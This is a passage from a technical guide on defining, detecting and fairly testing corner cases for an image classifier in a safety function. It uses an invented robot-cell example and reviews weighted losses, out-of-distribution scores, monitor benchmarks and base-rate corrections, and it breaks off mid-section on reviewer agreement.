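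Novelty is a practical criterion for a monitor, since a program can compare an input with the training data without knowing the right answer. But some new inputs are harmless, and a monitor that checks only for novelty can miss danger in familiar ones. Schmidt and colleagues leave to future work cases like a child who may step out from behind a parked car. The current image does not show the child, so the system would have to infer the danger from earlier images or prior knowledge. A technician who has just walked behind a pallet poses the same problem.

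A corner case can also be a sample that would greatly improve the model if the training set contained more like it. Active learning, in which a program selects the samples most worth labelling, is based on this idea. Such samples need not be rare or dangerous. What counts as a corner case also depends on the application. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a review conducted with the camera manufacturer Axis Communications, suggests looking for merely underrepresented scenarios for cameras that count people, whereas someone moving strangely to avoid detection would be a critical case for a security camera.

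The definitions give different answers for three scenes in the cell:

| Definition | A technician lies still, half hidden by a pallet, and the classifier finds her | The classifier misses an upright technician in good light | A new hoist stands in the empty cell, and the classifier answers "no person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | No, unless a tiny change flips the answer | Yes | No, unless a tiny change flips the answer |
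| Rare combination | Yes, if posture and concealment are both rare | No | No, only one condition is unusual |
| Unpredictable relevant object | No, she does not move | No, if she walks normally | No |
| Novelty | Yes, if the training data contain nothing similar | No | Yes |
| Value for training | Probably | Only if similar images also fail | Only if such objects cause false alarms |

### The relevance-weighted loss

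Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick combine relevance and expected error in one formula. They start from the expected loss of a model h, which is its loss l averaged over all inputs x and correct labels y. They then add a weight function w(x, y, c) for how much an error matters. The weight may depend on the input, on the label and on the task context c, such as the distance to an object or the weather. With p(x, y) as the joint probability density of inputs and labels, the relevance-weighted loss is

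E[w · l] = ∫∫ w(x, y, c) · l(h(x), y) · p(x, y) dx dy

This describes the model as a whole. To judge a single input, they hold x fixed, consider every label it could have, and choose the answer ŷ with the lowest weighted loss. The input is a corner case if

min over ŷ of ∫ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) dy > τ

where the engineer chooses the threshold τ. For a classifier, the integral over y becomes a sum over the classes.

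If the weight is the same for every label, the test reduces to weight × expected loss > τ. With a threshold τ of 0.5, an image with an expected loss of 0.4 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.2, so it is common data. An image with an expected loss of 0.15 and a weight of 5 scores 0.75, so it is a corner case.

The same test can be written as expected loss > τ/w. With a threshold of 0.5, a group of inputs with a weight of 5 meets the test if its expected loss exceeds 0.1. At a weight of 0.5, the expected loss would have to exceed 1, which is impossible if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An engineer who gives a group a weight no higher than the threshold has therefore ruled it out as a corner case before measuring anything. Only the ratio of threshold to weight matters, so doubling both changes nothing, and a threshold of 0.5 means little to an assessor who doesn't know how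 the engineers set the weights. In this respect, Schmidt and colleagues are right to criticise relevance weights as ambiguous.

### What more data can and cannot change

Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick also describe corner cases in words, as relevant cases with high predictive uncertainty that should improve the model if the training data contained more of them. This description does not match their formula, which uses the loss of the best possible predictor, one that outputs the true probabilities p(y | x). That loss comes from images that do not determine the correct label, so more data cannot reduce it.

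In the cell, reviewers could see a person in 30 of the 40 missed corner-case demands and could not tell in the other 10. For the 30 clear images, P(person | x) is practically 1, so the best predictor answers "person" and has an expected loss of about 0. Multiplied by any realistic weight, that loss stays below the threshold, so these images count as common data under the formula. They still fit the verbal description of corner cases, because more examples should help the classifier recognise such people. The weighted loss for the 10 unclear images can exceed the threshold, but those images do not fit the verbal description.

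If the weights depend on the label, the formula can fail to find any corner cases in a cell where misses weigh far more than false alarms. Suppose a miss has a weight of 100 and a false alarm a weight of 0.4, and an image has a 30% chance of showing a person. Answering "no person" has an expected weighted loss of 100 × 0.3 = 30, and answering "person" has one of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The best predictor therefore answers "person", and its expected loss is below the threshold of 0.5. The same is true for every other image, because the expected loss of answering "person" is never more than 0.4.

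In practice, engineers have to estimate p(y | x). In the example that accompanies the formula, a statistical classifier estimates it from a small sample, and the estimated loss is high both near the boundary between the classes and far from their centres. Such an estimate can reflect a lack of data as well as true ambiguity, which brings it closer to the verbal description.

But the estimate can be badly wrong if the classifier is overconfident. If it gives a crouching technician a 1% probability of being a person, the expected loss comes out at 0.01, and even with a weight of 5 the image scores only 0.05. Calibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match observed frequencies, corrects this only if new inputs resemble those used for the adjustment.

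Engineers should therefore state which loss they are weighting. The classifier's measured loss on labelled examples shows where it fails now. The best predictor's loss, which they can estimate from images that careful reviewers cannot classify, is what would remain after ideal training. For the cell's 200 corner-case demands, the measured loss is 0.20, and the best predictor's loss is 0.05 if it misses all 10 unclear cases. A weight of 5 turns these into 1.0 and 0.25, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Only the unweighted difference of 0.15 is a reason to collect more data.

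### Relevance weights in practice

Most work on relevance concerns automated driving, where the simplest measure is distance, with errors close to the car mattering more than errors far away. But distance doesn't account for movement, so many researchers prefer time to collision, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the cell, a robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s towards a technician one metre away would reach her in 4 seconds. An arm moving at 2 m/s would reach a technician three metres away in 1.5 seconds, so the person farther away is in more urgent danger. Another measure is vulnerability, since mistaking a pedestrian for open road can kill someone, while confusing two kinds of vegetation is usually harmless.

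In *What Does Really Count?* (2023), Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues combined several such measures for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it divides the number of correctly assigned pixels (TP) by the total of correct, wrongly added (FP) and missed pixels (FN). The weighted version multiplies only the errors by the relevance weight. If the weight w is the same for all pixels, it is

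weighted IoU = TP / (TP + w · (FP + FN))

A class with an ordinary IoU of 0.47 drops to 0.37 if its errors have a weight of 1.5. In the study, each pixel has its own weight, which is a scaled average of five criteria:

| Criterion | Pixels with a high weight | What the criterion expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdedness | Many pedestrians or riders nearby | Consequence and difficulty |
| Confidence | The network is unsure of its answer | Model uncertainty |
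| Spatial diversity | The predicted class is unusual in this part of the image | Rarity in the training data |
| Time to collision | Close to the camera | Consequence |
| Misclassification cost | The confusion could lead to severe injury | Consequence |

Two of these criteria have problems. Breitenstein and colleagues calculated time to collision assuming a constant speed of 50 km/h. This makes it proportional to distance, so it does not distinguish a parked car from an oncoming one at the same distance. The confidence criterion gives an error less weight when the network's confidence is high. In the cell, missing a technician with high confidence would therefore count less than missing one with low confidence, although a monitor that relies on low confidence would catch only the low-confidence miss.

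Misclassification costs come from a medical scale of injury severity and the sum of money associated with each grade. Breitenstein and colleagues point out that no generally accepted cost matrix exists.

They trained a network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested it on its validation images. They also picked three images by hand for each type of corner case. Cityscapes has no images with hardware faults, so they simulated motion blur for that type.

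| Images | Ordinary score | Weighted score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All validation images | 80.23% | 80.35% | +0.12 |
| All corner-case images | 74.12% | 72.33% | −1.79 |
| Sensor hardware | 79.48% | 78.98% | −0.50 |
| Physical effects, such as overexposure | 78.34% | 79.14% | +0.80 |
| Changed surroundings or weather | 54.06% | 48.98% | −5.08 |
| Unknown objects | 80.12% | 80.46% | +0.34 |
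| Known objects in unusual numbers | 78.01% | 75.71% | −2.30 |
| Known objects in unusual places | 76.21% | 74.92% | −1.29 |

Before weighting, the corner-case images scored about 6 percentage points lower than the validation set, and the weights widened this gap by about 2 points. Unknown objects, the usual example of a corner case, made almost no difference. But each type had only three images, so a single atypical image could change any of these results.

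Breitenstein and colleagues also simulated a dangerous error by relabelling part of a person as road. The image's ordinary score was 60.67%, close to the single-image average of 61.47%, while its weighted score was 56.03%. They give no weighted score for the image before the change, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the relabelled pixels. The experiment shows that an ordinary score can be close to average even when part of a person is missing.

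### Consequence, frequency and training emphasis

The five criteria measure different things, and an average hides which of them made a pixel "relevant". For a safety function, engineers need to keep three weights apart:

| Weight | Question | Basis | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How much harm could a miss cause? | Hazard analysis | Setting the safety target and ranking repairs |
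| Frequency | How often does this kind of demand occur in operation? | Site records and justified assumptions | The failure probability |
| Training emphasis | How strongly should this example influence the model? | Experiments with separate validation data | The training loss |

Confusion often starts when engineers treat a case as more relevant because it is rare. Suppose that in 10,000 entries to cells of the same kind, 100 technicians lie down and the classifier misses 20% of them, while 1,000 kneel and it misses 4%. It therefore misses 20 who lie down and 40 who kneel. If the possible injuries are equally severe, reducing the misses among kneeling technicians should come first. An engineer who multiplies the misses by a "relevance" of 10 for the rarer posture gets 200 against 40 and reverses the order. This counts frequency twice, first in the number of entries and then, in the opposite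 direction, in the weight.

Rarity can still be a sensible basis for deciding which data to emphasize in training. In regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) derives a "relevance function" from the density of the data, so that rare values get more emphasis whether or not they are dangerous. Most of the strategies it tested improved results on rare samples but often made them worse on frequent ones. Combining a model trained with extra emphasis and one trained without it considerably reduced this damage.

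A weight based on the model's uncertainty counts difficulty twice, because the loss already reflects it. If the weight is proportional to the error rate, a group with 20% errors has a weighted error rate 100 times that of a group with 2%, although its actual error rate is only 10 times as high.

Costs can also be counted twice, once in the training weights and again in the decision threshold. Ho (2020) proposes a loss function that uses real-world costs, such as financial impact, as training weights. Suppose the cell's engineers decide that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and train the classifier accordingly. If training works as intended, a threshold of 0.5 on the resulting score makes the classifier output "person" whenever the true probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, which is already the right threshold for a cost ratio of 10 to 1.

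A colleague who does not know about the training weights might then lower the score threshold from 0.5 to 1/11 for the same reason. The classifier would now output "person" whenever the true probability exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, as if a miss were a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. This unintended ratio would cause additional stops for the operators.

Some training weights don't depend on how serious an error would be or how often a case occurs. Tilted empirical risk minimisation, a method described on the AI research website AIhub, weights each example in proportion to e^(t · loss). With t = 1, an example with a loss of 3 has about 18 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. A mislabelled image can also have a high loss and therefore a large weight, so a large weight is not evidence that an example matters for safety.

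Severity can also be counted twice in the error budget. Analysts already consider the severity of an injury when they decide how reliable a safety function has to be, and the cell's budget of 0.001 per demand follows from that decision. If the engineers also gave every corner-case miss a severity weight of 6, the 40 misses in 200 demands would become a "miss rate" of 120%. This is not a probability, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the budget. Every missed demand counts once in that comparison. If some entries are much more dangerous than others, the hazard analysis should set a separate target for them.

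### Cases chosen because the model fails

If the engineers had built their corner-case set from demands that the classifier missed, the miss rate on that set would be 100%, however good the classifier was. The drop in performance from typical data would not be evidence that corner cases are hard, because choosing the set this way would guarantee a drop.

A test set built from one classifier's failures also makes comparisons unfair. Suppose classifiers A and B each miss 40 of the same 200 demands, and their errors are independent. If engineers test both on the 40 demands that A missed, A misses all 40 and B misses about 8. B appears five times as good, although the two are equally good on the full set. Real classifiers' errors usually overlap, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. A retrained version of A can also seem improved simply because it fails on different demands.

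Milder forms of this circularity are harder to notice. Engineers might select images on which the classifier has low confidence or that an older model misclassified. Similarly, the CODA road dataset was filtered to remove objects that a detector already recognised.

The 6-point difference in the ordinary score is informative because Breitenstein and colleagues selected their images by type of corner case. They expected the weighted score to drop further, because they designed it to penalise poor segmentation in areas affected by corner cases. They also suggest that future work could find corner cases by looking for images whose weighted score is much lower than their ordinary score. That is a reasonable way to search a large dataset, but the images it finds could not be used to measure how large the drop usually is.

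Engineers can still use a classifier's failures to repair it. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes corner cases that experts describe from those that appear when a model reaches its limits. Engineers can turn the second kind into the first by working out what the failures have in common. If several missed technicians were carrying large boxes, engineers can describe the condition as "carries a large object" and stage it again without running the classifier.

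### Fixing the criteria before the test

Circularity disappears if the engineers decide what counts as a corner case before they see the results. They can base the decision on experience, including failures of earlier classifiers, as long as the answers of the classifier under test do not determine which demands belong to the set. The criteria have to refer to things that people can observe or measure. For the cell, an illustrative list might look like this:

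| Condition | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Low posture | The hips are less than 50 cm above the floor |
| Concealment | Equipment hides more than half of the body from the camera |
| Poor visibility | The light at floor level is below 50 lux, or steam crosses the camera's view |
| Unusual outline | Clothing or a carried object hides the shape of the head and shoulders |

The engineers also have to decide whether one condition is enough to make a corner case or whether it takes two, as in EASA's definition. Either choice can work, but changing it after the test would change the miss rate.

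The criteria should describe the scene and not just the image. Bogdoll and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who is briefly hidden behind other road users. A description based only on the image in which she is hidden would omit her, so they keep her in the description and mark her as not visible. In a staged test, the engineers know where the technician is even when she is hidden from the camera. If they labelled the demands from the images, they might record the hardest ones as "no person" and leave those misses out of the results.

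Whoever applies the criteria should not know how the classifier answered. EASA's glossary defines independent datasets as sharing no data and having a certain level of statistical independence, and independent assurance as meaning that developers are not the only people who check their own work. For the cell, someone outside the development team could therefore sort demands that come from people and recordings not used in training.

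The list will never be complete. ARCADE describes one approach that deduces edge cases through systematic analysis, and another that treats them as unforeseeable and looks for them by monitoring vehicles on the road. The cell's engineers can use both. If the classifier overlooks a technician in a reflective apron during operation, they can add "reflective clothing" to the next version of the list. They can use the image of the technician for training, but they need fresh test demands for the new condition.

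A condition expected to be hard may also turn out to be easy. If the classifier detects nearly everyone who is in a low posture, that condition should stay in the results with its low miss rate. Removing it would raise the average miss rate, just as removing a condition with many misses would lower it.

The number of demands per condition also has to be fixed in advance. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of people in a low posture and 30% of people concealed by equipment, and that no demand involves both. The overall miss rate is 20% with 100 demands of each kind, but 15% for the same classifier with 150 low postures and 50 concealed people. Reporting a separate miss rate for each condition avoids this problem, and an assessor can later weight the rates by how often each condition occurs in operation.

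## Separating corner cases from typical operating data

The engineers of the automated cell can easily apply their written criteria to a staged demand because they arranged the scene themselves, but recordings from real operation come without a description. Suppose the operators of many similar cells pool recordings of 10,000 entries (an invented figure, like all the others for the cell). At two minutes per recording, one reviewer would need about 330 hours. This is slow but possible, and a complete review avoids most of the errors that automatic sorting introduces. A million recordings are too many to review this way, so engineers use a program to search for likely corner cases and have people check what it finds.

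### From a list of conditions to a frozen split

The work starts with a list of conditions from two sources. Hazard analysis supplies the situations in which a miss could injure someone, and the intended operating conditions supply the range of lighting, clothing and equipment the classifier must handle. Accident records alone underrepresent events that do not end in an accident. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* that 93.6% of the clips in their main source, a collection of dashcam accidents, showed a collision. They had to search social-media videos to add 31 categories of event that do not end in one. For the cell, near-miss reports and maintenance logs could fill the same gap.

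Next, engineers tag each recording with the conditions that existing records can confirm or rule out. They can use light meter readings to check whether the cell was dark, and a valve log to check whether steam was escaping. Conditions that nobody recorded stay untagged. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) defined operating conditions for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The conditions included good weather, but the dataset had no weather information, so the team could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images passed even this partial check, and the team removed the rest before training. In a safety function, recordings made outside the specified conditions need their own label, because a technician who enters the cell at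 such times still needs protection.

A program then scores the untagged recordings and flags those above a threshold. Vision-language models can also propose tags, but people have to check them. Manalu and colleagues tested 25 video models on 1,709 clips. When they asked GPT-5, a model from 2025, whether a clip showed anything unusual or dangerous, it answered yes for 97.8% of clips, but its explanation matched the actual event in only 46.5%. When they asked only what was unusual, the match fell to 20.0%. Every clip contained a corner case, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%, and the 97.8% doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would wrongly flag ordinary traffic.

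*AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) uses two models in sequence to find wrong labels in driving data. The first flags suspicious labels, and the second, a vision-language model, checks them. Without extra training, the vision-language model was good at spotting labels that gave the wrong object type but poor at judging whether a label was in the right place.

People review the flagged recordings. Ideally, these are mixed with a random sample of unflagged ones, and reviewers do not see the score or the classifier's answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a useful rule that reviewers see only the images the model receives when they judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The benchmark also drops cases too ambiguous for a defensible judgement, and Manalu and colleagues kept only events that are unmistakable in 16 frames.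 Both choices make sense for a benchmark, but in the cell they would delete the boot behind the pallet and lower the measured miss rate. Such demands should stay in the data with the label "undecided", and site records should be used to establish whether a person was there.

Finally, the engineers freeze the split between corner cases and typical data by storing the criteria, tags, scores, threshold and review decisions under one version number before they run the classifier under test. When they divide the data into training and test sets, they have to keep related recordings together. Dario and colleagues assigned each runway entirely to one set, because images of the same runway are so similar that a random division would leak training data into the test. In the cell, all recordings of one technician from the same day belong in the same set.

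Several of the scores below use a classifier's outputs or inner layers. If that classifier is the one under test, its behaviour influences which demands count as corner cases, and the fixed criteria were meant to prevent this. Using a separate reference network reduces the problem, as does using the score only to propose candidates and having reviewers decide by the written criteria alone.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

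A classifier usually turns its outputs into probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The simplest uncertainty score is 1 minus the largest probability. Another is the entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

An ensemble adds information. Engineers train M networks with different random starting values, average their probabilities into p̄, and subtract the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of the average:

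disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Suppose four networks each give the boot behind the pallet a 50% chance of being a person. The average of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, as does each network's prediction, so the disagreement is 0. For a technician in an inflatable suit, two networks give 99% and two give 1%. The average is still 50%, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. Both images have high entropy, but only the suit image has high disagreement, where more training data would help.

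Both scores miss confident errors. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) notes that neural networks can be overconfident on data unlike their training data. An ensemble helps only if its members make different errors. If none of the four networks was trained on examples of crawling people, all four may assign a 1% probability to a crawling person being a person, which would put both scores close to zero.

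### Distance in feature space

Distance scores ask how far an input lies from the training data, as measured inside a network. Engineers pass every training image through the network and store the activations of an inner layer as a vector z. They do the same with the new image and compare. A nearest-neighbour score takes the distance to the k-th closest training vector. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training vectors:

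D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training images vary little. A Gaussian mixture model describes the training vectors as several bell-shaped clusters and flags images in low-density regions.

These scores easily detect very unusual images. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that they work less well when unfamiliar images resemble the training data. In the cell, such an image could show a technician curled up next to a tarpaulin. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives two reasons why better tuning cannot remove all such errors. The network learned its features to separate the training classes, so they may not capture what is new about an image. The best way to measure distance also depends on the unfamiliar data, which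 engineers do not have in advance.

A network can also miss a person while its inner activations look normal. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor for such cases directly on examples of missed people, with additional knowledge from a large pretrained model. This suits a search for failures, but using it to define the corner-case group would be circular.

### Surprise adequacy

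Surprise adequacy compares an input with the nearest training examples of its own class and of other classes. In the distance-based version, engineers first record the activations α(x) for the input x. They find the training example a that is closest to x within the same class, and then the example b from any other class that is closest to a. The score is

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(a)‖ / ‖α(a) − α(b)‖

If x is 6 units from its own class, and that class is 4 units from the next, the score is 6/4 = 1.5. If x is 1 unit from its class, the score is 0.25. A corner case that happens to lie next to an unusual training example can therefore score low and be missed. To address this, *Corner case data description and detection* proposed three variants. The third measures both distances from x itself to the centres of small groups of neighbours.

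The experiments date from 2021 and used small networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 83 of 10,000 test images. Each score was evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original score had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the layer, and the third variant had 0.98 to nearly 1.00. On photographs of metal castings, the original score had an AUROC of only 0.76 to 0.80, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 for the third variant, but that test contained only about 15 errors.

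The evaluation counted only misclassified images as detectable corner cases, so it measures how well the score finds errors. Flagging an image that met a written criterion but was classified correctly would have counted as a false positive. In unlabelled recordings, the score has to use the classifier's prediction as the input's "own class". If the classifier labels a crawling technician "no person" and her activations lie close to those of an empty cell, the numerator is small and the score is too low to flag her.

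### Prediction error on video

Bolte and colleagues turned their comparison of predicted and real video frames into a score. The program subtracts the real frame from the predicted one. Both frames are slightly blurred first, since fine textures otherwise produce large errors in ordinary scenes. A second network assigns each pixel to a class, and the program sets the error to zero unless the class is one of eight that can move, such as people and cars. It then adds the squared errors eᵢ, with more weight for pixels near the bottom of the image, which are usually closer to the car:

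E = Σᵢ eᵢ² · [1 − hᵢ / (H − 1)]

Here hᵢ is the pixel's row, counted from the bottom, and H is the number of rows. The last step rescales E so that the lowest value in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. If engineers do this separately for each recording, even an uneventful one gets a frame with the maximum score, and a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a different original value of E in each recording. For the cell, they would need one scale for all recordings and a weight based on distance from the robot.

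Bolte and colleagues had no labelled corner cases, so they could not report a detection rate. In one demonstration video, a woman who suddenly crossed the road in a bend received the highest score. The score misses people who lie still. It also misses anyone the second network fails to recognise as a person, because the program then discards the prediction error at that person's position.

### Out-of-distribution scores

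An out-of-distribution score is any score that engineers use to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Uncertainty and distance often serve this purpose. Dario and colleagues restrict the term to scores computed from the input itself, because an odd activation may come from a fault in the model rather than an unfamiliar image.

Their own version measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image. It fits a distribution to each property in the training images and flags an image if any property lies in an extreme range, such as the outermost 1%. Another approach trains a network to reconstruct familiar images x as x̂ and uses the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² as the score. A third, called ODIN, works on the classifier's outputs fₖ, so Dario and colleagues would not count it as an input score. It divides them by a large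 "temperature" T before converting them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / T)

After a small deliberate change to the image, it flags inputs whose largest probability is low.

Scores based on image properties help detect glare, fog and a failing camera. They miss a technician lying on the floor in good light because she barely changes the brightness or the number of edges. Reconstruction can also miss her if she covers few pixels. Like other confidence scores, ODIN misses errors that the classifier makes confidently.

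### Corner cases as gaps in the training data

Older lists sort driving corner cases into pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario levels. In their October 2025 study, Schmidt and colleagues replaced these levels with two relations to the training data. They call a new object a semantic corner case and a change to the whole image a co-variate one.

| Older level | Example from the cell | In the new scheme |
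|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part of the image is overexposed | Co-variate |
| Domain | Red emergency lighting | Co-variate |
| Object | An unfamiliar hoist | Semantic |
| Scene | A person on top of the conveyor | Semantic, or no corner case if the model ignores location |
| Scenario | A technician has just walked behind a pallet | Only partly covered, since one image lacks the context |

Formally, a semantic corner case requires a label with a probability near zero in the training data. Neither label in the cell meets this requirement, because the only labels are "person" and "no person" and both are common. A person in a new posture under ordinary lighting still fits the general definition of a corner case, a combination of input and label with near-zero probability, but fits neither subtype unless the engineers also label postures.

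Schmidt and colleagues trained two segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, on Cityscapes street scenes, then tested whether either of two scores could distinguish Cityscapes images from images with other weather, locations or cameras. One score was the density of U3HS's activations under a Gaussian mixture model. The other was each network's uncertainty, averaged over all pixels. FPR@95 is the error rate on one group of images when the threshold is set so that the score classifies 95% of the other group correctly, so lower values are better.

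| Test images | Density: FPR@95 | Density: AUROC | Uncertainty of U3HS: AUROC | Uncertainty of Prior2Former: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 0.8% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 70.2% |
| A2D2, another driving dataset | 0.6% | 99.9% | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| ACDC, adverse weather and night | 0.3% | 99.9% | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| Cityscapes with rain | 4.5% | 99.1% | 44.6% | 49.7% |
| Cityscapes with fog | 64.1% | 84.5% | 50.2% | 66.0% |

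A nearest-neighbour score, based on the 50th-closest training image, did about as well as density. Averaged uncertainty was mostly worse than chance, meaning the networks tended to assign lower uncertainty to the unfamiliar images. Schmidt and colleagues explain that the uncertainty estimates were designed for small unknown objects and that averaging hides where in the image the uncertainty lies. The density results were probably excellent partly because the datasets used different cameras. In the cell, recordings from the same camera would be harder to separate.

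Denser fog was easier to detect, with an FPR@95 of 84.3% for light, 44.8% for medium and 7.0% for dense fog. Prior2Former's segmentation score fell from 75.8% in light fog to 68.5% in dense fog, so the fog that was hardest to detect also reduced segmentation performance the least. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations above 90% between detection and the loss of segmentation performance, but each is based on only three fog levels.

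They also simulated sensor faults with noise and white boxes. Detection improved as the faults became more severe, but boxes smaller than 0.7% of the image went mostly undetected, and the analysis excluded them. In a full-HD image, 0.7% is a square about 120 pixels wide, and a hand or boot beside a pallet can easily be smaller. The density score averages activations over the whole image, so it is poorly suited to small details. For new objects, the study relies on the networks' pixel-by-pixel uncertainty and mainly cites earlier evaluations.

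The test of combined corner cases added fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of road scenes with obstacles. Prior2Former's obstacle detection hardly changed, but even light fog raised U3HS's false-positive rate (FPR@95) from 26.1% to 45.4%. The density score barely detected this light fog, with an AUROC of 60.5%. Even in dense fog, its FPR@95 was 47.8% on these images, compared with 7.0% on Cityscapes. In the cell, thin steam around a technician on the floor could also make the technician harder to detect while being hard to detect itself, so staged tests should include combinations as well as single conditions.

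### How well the scores find errors

A classifier can label an unusual image correctly, so Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, scored monitors separately on detecting unusual data and detecting errors. Rejecting a correctly classified image in heavy snow counts as a success on the first score but a failure on the second. They tested three monitors on 79 datasets with new classes, noise, severe sensor faults, shifted conditions and adversarial attacks. One monitor used reconstruction, another checked internal activations against the ranges seen in training, and the third was ODIN.

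Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Results varied widely on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. The reconstruction monitor reached 0.81 for road signs in heavy snow and −0.28 for the same signs in dense fog. On familiar road signs, the classifier alone scored 0.96, and adding a monitor lowered this to between 0.50 and 0.64 because the monitors rejected many correct answers. The figures are mainly of historical interest because the classifier was a small network with about 100,000 parameters and the researchers had to choose some thresholds themselves.

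In their newer runway experiment, Dario and colleagues used a modern object detector that made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. They compared a check of operating conditions, the score based on image properties, and a check of the detector's internal activations. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

| Check | Images flagged | Share of all errors caught | Flagged images that contain an error |
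|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Inner activations | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Errors occurred in 20.2% of all images in this test set, so the first two checks were hardly better than picking images at random. Only the check on inner activations picked out images with a noticeably higher error rate. The three checks caught different errors, but together they flagged two fifths of all images and still missed half of the errors.

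The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With the strongest noise, the image-property score caught every error, but only because it flagged every image, while the activation check caught about 6% of errors. With medium frosted blur, both caught 16%. Engineers therefore can't safely rely on any single score in conditions they have not tested.

### When corner cases are rare

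When corner cases are rare, even a good score flags mostly typical demands. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 pooled entries are corner cases, and a score flags 90% of them and 5% of typical demands. It would then flag 90 corner cases and 495 typical demands.

| | Corner cases | Typical demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

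The score flags 5.85% of entries, but only 90 of the 585 flagged entries, or about 15%, are corner cases. Using the flagged share as the corner-case share would overestimate the number of corner cases almost sixfold.

The error rate, by contrast, is too low. If the chance of a flag within each group does not depend on whether the classifier errs, then at the cell's miss rates of 20% and 0.1%, the flagged set contains about 18 misses from corner cases and 0.5 from typical demands. That is 18.5 in 585, or 3.2%, instead of 20%. The two mistakes cancel out as long as the engineers use both figures only for the data they came from. They no longer cancel if someone assumes a higher share of corner cases elsewhere and multiplies that share by 3.2%.

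The share can be corrected. Let f be the flagged share, d the detection rate and r the false-flag rate. Then f = πd + (1 − π)r, where π is the true corner-case share, and therefore

π = (f − r) / (d − r) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

When corner cases are rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate because it subtracts two similar numbers. If the real false-flag rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same flagged share would give π = 0.4%. If the rate were 4%, it would give π = 2.2%.

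Reviewing the flagged entries is more reliable. If reviewers confirm 90 corner cases, the engineers divide by the detection rate of 0.9 and estimate a total of 100, without needing the false-flag rate. This estimate still depends on the detection rate, which may come from staged scenes. The engineers can check that rate by reviewing a random sample of 500 unflagged entries. If the rate is 90%, the sample has about a 59% chance of containing no corner cases. If the rate is only 45%, there are 110 corner cases among the unflagged entries, and the sample would contain about six on average.

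The miss rate has a similar correction. With q as the confirmed share of corner cases among flagged entries,

e(corner) = [e(flagged) − (1 − q) · e(typical)] / q

With q = 0.154, this turns 3.16% back into 20%. The result depends on the independence assumption, and uncertainty scores can err in either direction. All 100 corner cases together contain 20 misses. If the score fails to flag the confident misses, all 10 unflagged corner cases could be misses, which would leave a miss rate of 10 in 90, or 11%, among the flagged ones. If the score flags every miss, that rate is 20 in 90, or 22%.

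Published figures often hide this problem because AUROC does not depend on how rare corner cases are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for rare inputs, because precision is the share of flags that are correct. But this measure depends on the mix of images in the test. On images of Indian roads, the averaged uncertainty of U3HS scored 73.8% on this measure despite an AUROC of 9.5%, which is possible only because unfamiliar images made up most of the test. Engineers therefore have to recalculate precision for the share of unfamiliar images they expect in operation.

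### Signs of a bad split

A split is suspect if it changes with the version of the classifier. Suppose two versions each flag 585 entries, but only 300 entries are on both lists. If reviewers find the same 90 corner cases on each list, the difference has only added some review time. If they confirm different cases, the split depends on the model, and comparing the two versions would partly mean comparing two test sets.

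Disagreement between reviewers shows that the criteria are unclear. Simple agreement can look high because most flagged entries are typical. Suppose two reviewers each find 90 corner cases among the 585, but only 50 are the same. They agree on 505 entries, or 86%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

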